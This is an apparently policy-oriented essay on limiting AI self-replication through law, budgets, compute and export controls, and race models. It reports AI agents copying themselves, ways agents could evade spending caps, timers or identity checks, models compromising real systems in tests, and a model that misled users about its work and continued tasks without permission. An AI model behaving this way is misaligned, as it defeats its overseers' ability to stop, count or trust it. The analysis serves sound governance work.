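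The Beijing statement is not law, and it raises the same difficulty as the ban by referring to what a system is *able* to do. The title of the first Fudan study states that AI had crossed the self-replicating red line. The agents in that study had the ability that worried the scientists, but they used it with approval, because a person had told them to copy themselves. A legal rule should focus on copying without approval, and regulators should use tests of ability to decide which models need the most careful containment.

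AI companies have meanwhile relaxed their own rules on autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. A developer can therefore find that a model is good at copying itself and still release it without breaking its own policy.

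### Reproduction centres and shared budgets

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, propose that evolving robots should reproduce only in one or a few centres. Staff could count the robots, limit how many each centre makes per day, test each new one before release, and stop all reproduction by shutting the centres down.

The daily limit is the most useful part of the plan for AI agents. If a provider allows at most 100 new instances a day, there can be no more than 6,000 after 60 days, while a lineage that doubled every three days would have reached a million. The limit makes growth linear instead of exponential, which gives people time to notice a fault. A company that hosts a model could enforce the limit by requiring a permit from a central service before any instance starts.

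Eiben and colleagues expect evolving robots to find ways around such controls, for instance by no longer sharing data about themselves. They suggest compulsory recorders, like those in aircraft, and control over the supply of some ingredient that every robot needs. Robots also need a factory, whereas a software agent that has its weights can use any sufficiently powerful computer as a reproduction centre. For software, the closest equivalent to a scarce ingredient is chips, which is one reason for rules on access to computing power.

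*Budgets* are easier to introduce because any company can set one for its own agents, but a budget must cover all of an agent's descendants. Suppose a company allows an agent to spend $1,000 a month and start ten sub-agents. If each sub-agent gets the same allowances, the third generation of sub-agents will have 1,000 members, which together can spend $1 million a month. Total spending cannot exceed $1,000 if the agent and all its descendants share the original budget. A limit on the number of instances should be shared the same way.

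An agent that is allowed to spend whatever it earns can exceed its budget, so its earnings should go into an account that only the owner can draw on. The bank or payment company should enforce the spending cap, since an agent that can edit its own code might remove a cap written there. Warning signs would include repeated payments just below the level that needs approval, and more running instances than the owner's records list.

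### Identity checks and two American bills

An identity check connects an agent to a person who can answer for it. This helps victims and investigators, but it does not limit copying unless somebody also counts the copies or can revoke their access.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. Its main purpose is to open large online platforms to competing agents that shop, post or manage accounts for users, according to *AI AGENT Act*, a summary from his office. The agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), protect users' data and act in users' interests. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that agents would have to keep records that others could audit, and that the FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules. The June draft also required providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, according to CyberScoop's *Warner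 bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*.

The bill has several gaps as a limit on self-replication. Providers register, so one registration could cover any number of instances. The draft covered only platforms with more than 50 million monthly users, and it did not let the FTC stop them from accepting unregistered agents. An agent that controls a user's browser and acts as if it were the user falls outside the bill's system. The bill also does not assign liability when an agent exceeds its instructions. It might increase the number of agents in circulation, because large platforms could no longer refuse outside agents that met the bill's conditions.

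Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler wrote the Stop Rogue AI Act for organisations that run agents on their own networks. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that a federal standards agency would have a year to write guidance on verifying what agents do, keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, and maintaining a continuous inventory of agents. The inventory would help companies spot unauthorised copies. If a company's inventory lists 400 agents but 430 are on its network, the company would need to account for the other 30.

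The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. The bill sets no limit on the number of copies, and its inventories would not cover agents on home devices or on servers that a criminal rents. An organisation that discovered a stray agent would still need another law, or a server company's help, to stop copies running elsewhere.

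### Agents that pay for their own servers

Qu and colleagues distinguish four levels of independence, each of which leaves people with a different way to stop the agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools while a sponsor pays | The sponsor ends the process or cancels its passwords |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | The server company shuts it down, whatever its bank balance |
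| 3 | Start copies with other server companies | Several companies act faster than it copies itself |
| 4 | Change its own methods when conditions change | The same companies, if they also keep updating their defences |

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue at least covers its costs, including those of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can do this for long. They cite a report of an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but that revenue alone does not show whether the agent broke even.

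In 2025, the best agents completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. That result is weak evidence about what newer agents can earn, and the test does not measure profit after costs.

The clearest documented case is Spore.fun, which started in 2024. Hu and Fangting (2026) report in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that Spore.fun's agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their costs, and create successor agents. Under market pressure, some lineages survived and others died out, and descendants came to behave differently from one another. Spore.fun is much closer to the ecosystem scenario than ordinary commercial agents are, but people set it up, and its tokens raise money only if somebody buys them.

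Spore.fun's agents run in sealed areas of a chip, which prevent even the person who deployed an agent from reading its keys or signing payments for it. Ordering that person to empty the agent's wallet might therefore achieve nothing. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet does not make an agent independent, because operators can still shut down the models and servers it relies on. Exchanges can also stop trading its tokens, and companies that issue dollar-backed cryptocurrencies can freeze its holdings. These measures may only pause the agent, since on some networks anyone can revive it years later by paying its bills.

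The best time to limit an agent's self-copying is before the agent starts. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer arrangements in which copies share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. Investigators can trace those payments to the developer, and if all the copies depend on a shared wallet, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the money. A law could require such a wallet for any agent allowed to buy computing time. Developers who wanted an unstoppable agent would ignore the law, but server companies could refuse customers without such a wallet.

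### Sub-agents, published weights and missing owners

Ordinary software starts copies of itself all the time. A coding agent may launch 50 helpers to test different parts of a program, and a website may add servers when traffic rises. Nobody approves each copy, and requiring approval would make such tools much slower. The owner can safely approve the whole group in advance if the number of helpers is capped, each one stops at a set time, none has more access than the agent that launched it, and one command stops them all. The owner should test that command regularly, since a helper that has moved outside the permitted system may not receive it.

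Open weights are harder to control because no one can recall them. Developers and hosting sites can delete their own copies, but not those on private machines. A developer may be able to sue an identifiable user who breaches the licence, but that user's copy will still work. Developers also cannot rely on a model's refusals. The larger Qwen model refused to take part in 62% of its first-stage runs, but Air and colleagues note that users can remove the safety training behind such refusals by training the model further.

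Before a developer publishes a model, a regulator should test whether the model can copy itself from start to finish, and should also test a version without safety training. The tests need good supporting software. Guan and colleagues found that such software made up for many of a small model's weaknesses, so testing the model by itself would underestimate the danger. Even careful testers can't anticipate all the software that users will write later, which is a reason to leave a margin of safety.

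Once a model has been published, the most useful limits apply to the machines where copies could run. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024. Such rules make it harder for any worm to spread, whether or not it uses AI, and they don't depend on identifying the model or its developer.

Some agents may have no identifiable owner because the owner has died, lost the password to a wallet, or belonged to an online group that has stopped meeting. Hu and Fangting explore this through a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then look for ways to defeat it. Criminals could forge a death certificate to steal an agent. An agent could also hire people to pass identity checks and register an invented owner, and each added check makes a convincing false identity more valuable.

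A simpler safeguard is to make agents stop unless their owners renew them, say every 30 days. If the owner dies, the agent stops within a month without anyone having to prove the death. The server company should enforce the deadline, because an agent might alter its own timer. Renewal does not prove that the owner is real, but requiring a deposit large enough to cover likely harm would make it expensive to invent one.

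If an agent is already running without an owner, a court needs the power to give orders to the companies that host it and process its payments. A court could also let the government delete unwanted copies from machines in the United States. In an operation that the Justice Department announced in January 2024, the FBI obtained court permission to delete malware from hundreds of privately owned routers that Chinese state hackers had taken over. Removing AI copies from machines abroad would require foreign help.

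### What a legal definition would have to exclude

The second Fudan study defines self-replication as an AI system autonomously creating a running, separate copy with the same functions, on a device it can access. That works well for an experiment. As a criminal offence it would cover a good deal of harmless activity, so a law would have to exclude:

- copies that a person starts, such as a user running a downloaded model
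- sub-agents and extra servers within limits that the owner has set and can enforce
- backups, and moves from one server to another in which the old copy stops
- an agent installing a model because a user asked for it, within that user's own account
- research in a properly isolated environment

In other respects the Fudan definition is too narrow for a law. When Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen's weights on another machine, it did not copy itself, but the danger from an unauthorised agent would have been much the same. An agent can also pass on its code, instructions and memory while renting a hosted model, so its copies contain no weights. The company hosting the model can stop those copies more easily, but the law should still count them as self-copying.

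A workable offence might therefore be to knowingly or recklessly release an agent that can start further agents, unless an identifiable person has set limits on their number, location and duration and can enforce them. The limits would have to cover all the agent's descendants. A standing instruction to rent another server whenever there is enough money would not count as such a limit, because it sets no maximum.

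The exemption for research should apply only if somebody has checked the isolation of the test environment before the test, since researchers can sincerely believe that an environment is sealed when it is not. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised real systems during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the test environment connected. Guan and colleagues isolated their network with controls outside the machines that the worm could attack, which is a sensible minimum for lawful tests of self-replication.

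## Controlling access to computing power

An agent with no licence and no identifiable owner still needs a chip to run on, and chips are easier to control than published models. Officials cannot recall published weights, and the best open models are only months behind the closed ones. A rule on chips has to bind only a handful of companies, because Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. Production of AI chips also depends on high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce.

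The supply of chips also limits the total number of instances. When every chip is busy, a lineage can add instances only by displacing another's or by using its chips more efficiently. Whoever allocates chips therefore influences which lineages spread, even without judging how any of them behaves.

### Training a model and running its copies

Most compute rules deal with *training*, the calculation that produces a model's weights. But how far a model spreads depends mainly on *inference*, the calculation a finished model performs whenever it answers or acts. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of closely connected chips for weeks, while an instance of a small open model can run on a single chip.

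Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. At 40% of their top speed, that many H100s would take about four days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the usual American threshold for regulating a model. The threshold does not limit how many instances of a model the same chips run during the rest of the year.

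Raw speed is also a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, adds memory and the links between chips to the comparison. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference, and Epoch expects the growth to slow. The raw computing power sold each quarter has grown at a similar rate to total raw compute, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

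### How many copies one data centre can run

In the tests by Air and colleagues, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights copied itself. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 54 gigabytes, so it fits into the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. A data centre with 700,000 H100s could therefore run 700,000 separate copies.

| Growth of the data centre | Copies today | In one year | In two years |
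|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales | 700,000 | 1.75 million | 4.4 million |
| 4.6-fold a year, like capacity to run agents | 700,000 | 3.2 million | 14.8 million |

The last row is probably too high, because it assumes two more years at a pace that Epoch expects to slow. There could still be more agents than copies, since several agents can share one set of weights. But each agent also needs memory for its task history, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents with long histories now dominate commercial inference.

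In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips made worldwide over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. They base this on projected shipments of memory, which is scarce, and warn that delays in building data centres could mean the agents arrive later.

Any fixed limit on copies would soon need revision. If the number of copies in a data centre grew 4.6-fold a year, a centre with 700,000 copies would reach a limit of one million in about three months.

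### Training thresholds

Thresholds on training compute are in force in California and the European Union, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Distillation and better training methods already weaken them. A developer can also train a smaller model and run it longer on each task, which moves compute from training to inference, where these laws don't count it.

A threshold meant to control spread would apply to the total chip-hours each lineage uses. For example, a lineage might need approval once it used more than 7.2 million H100-hours a month, the equivalent of 10,000 chips running continuously. Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers. It would be harder to find out which model each customer runs, because a customer could rename a model or modify it slightly.

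### Identity checks on cloud customers

A cloud company that checks identities finds out who is renting its chips and, for a large order, who owns the renter. It can then refuse the customer or report the order. In January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Some checks in force are narrower. In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for selling certain chips to China in a rule titled *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition is that the company receiving the chips must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

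Customers can defeat such checks by renting through shell companies or splitting an order. If a cloud company looks closely only at orders above 1,000 chips, someone who wants 10,000 can place twenty orders for 500 under different names. To catch this, companies would have to compare customers' payment details and ultimate owners, and share what they find with one another.

Like identity checks on agents, these checks give officials someone to contact when the number of instances rises unexpectedly, but they do not limit copying by themselves.

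### Export controls and the defence bill

An *export control* requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The United States has tightened its controls on chips for China, with interruptions, since October 2022. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing worldwide, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rescission also removed the export-control category the rule had created for model weights.

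The US government does not allow Nvidia to sell its Blackwell chips to China, but considers licences for the H200, a chip one generation older, case by case. Under the January 2026 rule, shipments of such a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States, so the maximum rises with American demand. The limit has little effect at the moment because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences.

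Congress may soon write much of this policy into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
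| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips |

The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) announced in July that the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach all three bills on December 3. They are not yet law, but CFR's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) predicts that Congress will pass them by the end of the year.

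At the growth rate You found, the computing power sold each quarter would almost quadruple during an 18-month ban, so a country that missed those sales would fall far behind in the number of instances it could run. The MATCH Act would work more slowly, by limiting how many chips China can make for itself.

### What is known about smuggling

Export controls fail when buyers obtain the chips anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

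Senators mainly asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. CFR's Chris McGuire recounts its history, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*. In October 2023 the United States blocked chip sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a new Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese company Alibaba then became its main customer. Suppliers needed no licence to ship chips to Megaspeed because it was registered as a Singaporean company.

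Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is under US trade restrictions. Aivres can buy the chips without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

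Nobody has established how many chips Megaspeed or anyone else diverted. McGuire considers this the most important question the hearings left open. The best public figure covers only the route through Malaysia. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China that way.

New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, including the buildings and power supply, or $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power. At that price, $3 billion buys the equivalent of roughly 60,000 H100s, which could run 60,000 copies of the Qwen model. If somebody assembled them in one place, they could instead perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks, so smuggling on this scale is enough to train a frontier model.

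The controls can still work when some chips are smuggled, because smugglers have to pay middlemen and risk seizure, which makes each instance more expensive to run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This gap is consistent with the controls having an effect, although American companies' greater spending explains part of it and a count by country may miss smuggled chips.

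### Renting chips in another country

A company that cannot import a chip can rent one abroad and use it over the internet. BIS tried to stop Chinese companies from doing this on a large scale with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

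"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's top speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but they could run 760 copies of the Qwen model today. If the capacity to run agents keeps growing faster than raw compute, as it did in the year to mid-2026, then in two years newer chips within the same limit could run about 2,400 copies. The rule is much better at preventing frontier training than at limiting copies of small models.

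The limit applies to a single data centre or to a linked group that shares work as one system. A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centres without exceeding it. This arrangement would be awkward for training, which needs fast connections between chips, but suitable for running separate agents. A company can also hide its ownership, as the Megaspeed case suggests.

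To make diversion harder, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Purchases by companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet certain conditions and the exporter reports them. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a CFR fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Who wrote the rule matters in practice because BIS has to decide what "linked" means in doubtful cases.

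### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would help officials notice when a chip has moved. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and location checks by "ping" as ways to do this.

In a ping check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the exchange. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, so faking a nearby location would require stealing the chip's key.

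Smugglers can more easily disconnect the chip from the internet. The check works only if officials investigate chips that do not respond, but honest owners also disconnect chips for repairs or security. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it remotely. Huizenga's amendment to the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) would have started with a government assessment of which mechanisms can verify chips reliably.

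Nvidia announced on November 30, without waiting for the law, that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits, according to Faisal. This should make it harder for a registered customer to pass chips on secretly. It does much less about a buyer who has already obtained chips through a shell company and never installs the software.

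### Limits built into the chip

Manufacturers could also build chips that work only while their owner holds a current permit. The manufacturer might, for example, issue a signed code that is valid for 90 days, and the chip would stop working when the code expired. Smuggled chips would then become useless within three months, even offline. A weaker measure would limit how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, which would hinder training but still let the chip run small models by itself.

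Such limits are still mostly proposals. The Chip Security Act, as Faisal describes it, deals with tracking and counting chips and would not require them to shut down. Nvidia has opposed compulsory "kill switches", arguing that hackers could exploit them.

In 2021 Nvidia tried a simpler limit, selling a graphics card designed to slow down when it detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the restriction, and miners later found ways around it on other cards. A permit requirement that relies on a key built into the chip should be much harder to bypass, but governments would be among those trying. If they succeeded with one chip design, the same method might work on millions of chips. New chips would also take years to design and produce, and chips already in use would not have the limit.

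### Efficiency, home devices and the power to ration

The main technical objection is that AI keeps needing less compute for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the low end, $81 of work today would cost $1 in two years. Some of this drop comes from cheaper chips rather than from needing less compute. Even so, a fixed limit on compute would allow many more instances at the same level of performance each year.

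Limits on compute remain more effective at controlling a lineage's share of AI systems than its number of copies, because shares stay the same when every lineage becomes cheaper to run by the same factor. Compute rules can therefore keep a risky commercial agent in the minority for years. They are much less useful against something like a self-copying worm, because a few thousand copies may do great damage whatever their share.

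Home devices present a similar problem. A million television boxes like those that Zhou and Freeman used would run about 67,000 copies of a small model, very slowly. These copies could not compete with a data centre for paid work, but they might keep a lineage running after every cloud company had removed it. Export controls will not stop people from buying television boxes, so security rules for the devices matter more here.

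Compute rules also threaten privacy. To enforce a limit on a particular lineage, a cloud company might have to inspect its customers' models and data, which can include medical records and trade secrets. Counting chip-hours and checking who owns a customer reveal much less and are enough to enforce most of the rules above. Inspecting what a customer is running should require specific evidence and, preferably, a court order.

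The most serious political objection is that rationing gives power to whoever does it. Officials could use licences to favour companies that support the government, or to deny chips to a critic's product. Even a rule made in good faith can favour some lineages for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, the November exemption for American companies makes it easier for them than for local rivals to build data centres in Singapore or Brazil, which helps whichever models they choose to host.

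Chips would be rationed by price even without any rule. Demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), so the companies that can pay most, or that Nvidia chooses to supply first, already get chips before others. A government that rations compute should at least have to publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and let companies appeal to a court. It should also exempt small purchases. A university that wants 50 chips to study a model's faults adds little to the number of AI copies in the world, and its researchers may find a defect that companies with 700,000 chips have missed.

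## Whether rules hold when firms compete

A careful firm loses money or time to liability, licences and limits on copying or compute. A rival that ignores them avoids these losses and can use the advantage to spread its own models. A rule therefore has to be strong enough that obeying it remains the better business decision.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to test a new agent properly or cut corners. The invented profits below are in millions of dollars, after subtracting each firm's expected losses from accidents.

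| | Firm B is careful | Firm B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 10, B earns 140 |
| **Firm A cuts corners** | A earns 140, B earns 10 | A earns 70, B earns 70 |

A firm earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It earns 140 instead of 100 against a careful rival, and 70 instead of 10 against a careless one. Both firms therefore cut corners and earn 70, although each would have earned 100 if both had been careful.

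Suppose a regulator catches corner-cutting with probability *q* and imposes a fine *F*, so the expected fine is *qF*. If a firm's rival is careful, the firm does better by being careful too when 140 − *qF* is less than 100, so *qF* must exceed 40. If the rival cuts corners, the firm does better by being careful when 70 − *qF* is less than 10, so *qF* must exceed 60.

| Chance of detection | Fine that keeps a firm careful if its rival is careful | Fine that keeps it careful whatever its rival does |
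|---|---|---|
| 10% | $400 million | $600 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $300 million |
| 60% | $67 million | $100 million |

When the expected fine is between $40 million and $60 million, each firm is careful only if it expects the other to be. A credible promise or an inspector both firms trust can then decide the outcome. Above $60 million, each firm is careful regardless of what it expects the other to do.

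Tripling the chance of detection deters firms as much as tripling the fine, and it also works on firms that could not pay a larger fine. A fixed fine deters less as the market grows. If profits double in a year, a $300 million fine that was just large enough must rise to $600 million.

### A race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

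A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *se*. But it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

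The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1.5, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

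In this model, more teams and more enmity raise the risk, although extra teams can lower it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Knowing rivals' capabilities also raises the risk, because a leader who sees a close rival has a reason to skimp on safety. When every capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.3, so the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

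This is a reason to worry about public rankings of AI models, which show every firm how close its rivals are. It is a much weaker objection to laws that make firms disclose their *precautions*, because a firm that can see its rivals being careful has less to fear from being careful itself.

The model explains why a racing firm might want a regulator, though it doesn't include one. In the case with a 25% risk, each team's expected payoff is 0.375. If only one team adopts complete safety, it wins less often and its payoff falls to about 0.35. If a law forces both teams to adopt it, each still wins half the time and its payoff rises to 0.5.

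### When regulating a race helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models firms that imitate whichever strategy earns most. Firms earn some income in each round of development, and the first to finish all the rounds wins a large prize. Careful firms pay for safety. Unsafe firms move *s* times as fast (*s* now stands for speed), but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. A regulator may also catch an unsafe firm in any round, and the firm then loses that round's income.

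Two unsafe firms reach the prize *s* times sooner than two careful ones. If the prize is close and much larger than the income from each round, each unsafe firm earns *s*(1 − *p*) times as much per unit of time as it would if both were careful. Both firms therefore do better with caution if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe firm that races a careful one takes the whole prize, so other firms are tempted to copy it. Under the same conditions, caution spreads only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

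If cutting corners makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Risk of a setback | Better for the firms together | What imitation produces | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Speed | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Caution | Speed | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Caution | Caution | None |

When more firms compete, regulation helps in a wider range of conditions and the bottom row disappears, because at least one firm is likely to be unsafe. But when the prize is distant, careful firms tend to win without help, and strict monitoring can do harm by suppressing risks worth taking.

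The claim that regulation can be harmful depends on whose losses are counted. Han and colleagues average the payoffs of the firms in the race, and spreading the loss from a setback among them does not change the thresholds for a close prize. But a failed agent can also hurt people outside the race. If each setback causes outsiders a loss ten times a firm's half of the prize, the lower threshold falls from 33% to about 3%, and enforcing safety is worthwhile in most of the range marked as harmful in the table.

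The model also suggests that fines on current income do little when the prize is close, because even an unsafe firm that loses its income in every later round can still win the prize. A regulator needs the power to withhold the prize, for example by refusing permission to deploy the winning system, which favours licensing over modest fines in such races.

### Anthropic's changed promise

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model reached a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and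 Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

The promise was always weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy's second version already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because that could trigger a costly pause. The company kept its existing safeguards.

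Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every close competitor has contained its own risks. It does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, because the leader in that model takes full safety precautions only when it has a large lead. The policy therefore leaves out the case that is most dangerous in that model.

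Anthropic's second condition resembles the strategy of some firms in Han and colleagues' model, which start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. When the prize was within close reach, adding such firms did not change the conditions under which caution spreads. Conditional promises probably help only if a regulator has already removed most of the gain from cutting corners.

The day before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories.

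Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that safety is practical and rivals copy it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team usually makes the race more dangerous, so this defence works only if Anthropic makes its rivals careful enough to outweigh the danger it adds by competing. Williams and Freund provide some evidence of imitation. They report that eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, but worry that the same companies may now copy the retreat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

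### Releases that firms held back

Some firms have still given up speed for safety. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, a week after it paused training of its most advanced models. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done, and that it continued tasks without permission. Zeff calls such a cancellation rare.

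Anthropic followed on November 30. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. The company had also paused some general releases until it could better detect misuse (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

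These decisions refute the simplest view of the race, in which competition never allows a firm to wait. But OpenAI intended to move on to more capable models, and both companies acted after a summer of widely reported break-ins by AI agents. They also slowed down within about ten weeks of each other, while industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. Firms that are careful only when they expect their rivals to be careful would behave the same way.

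Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after its announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had spread the weekend before and may have affected the price.

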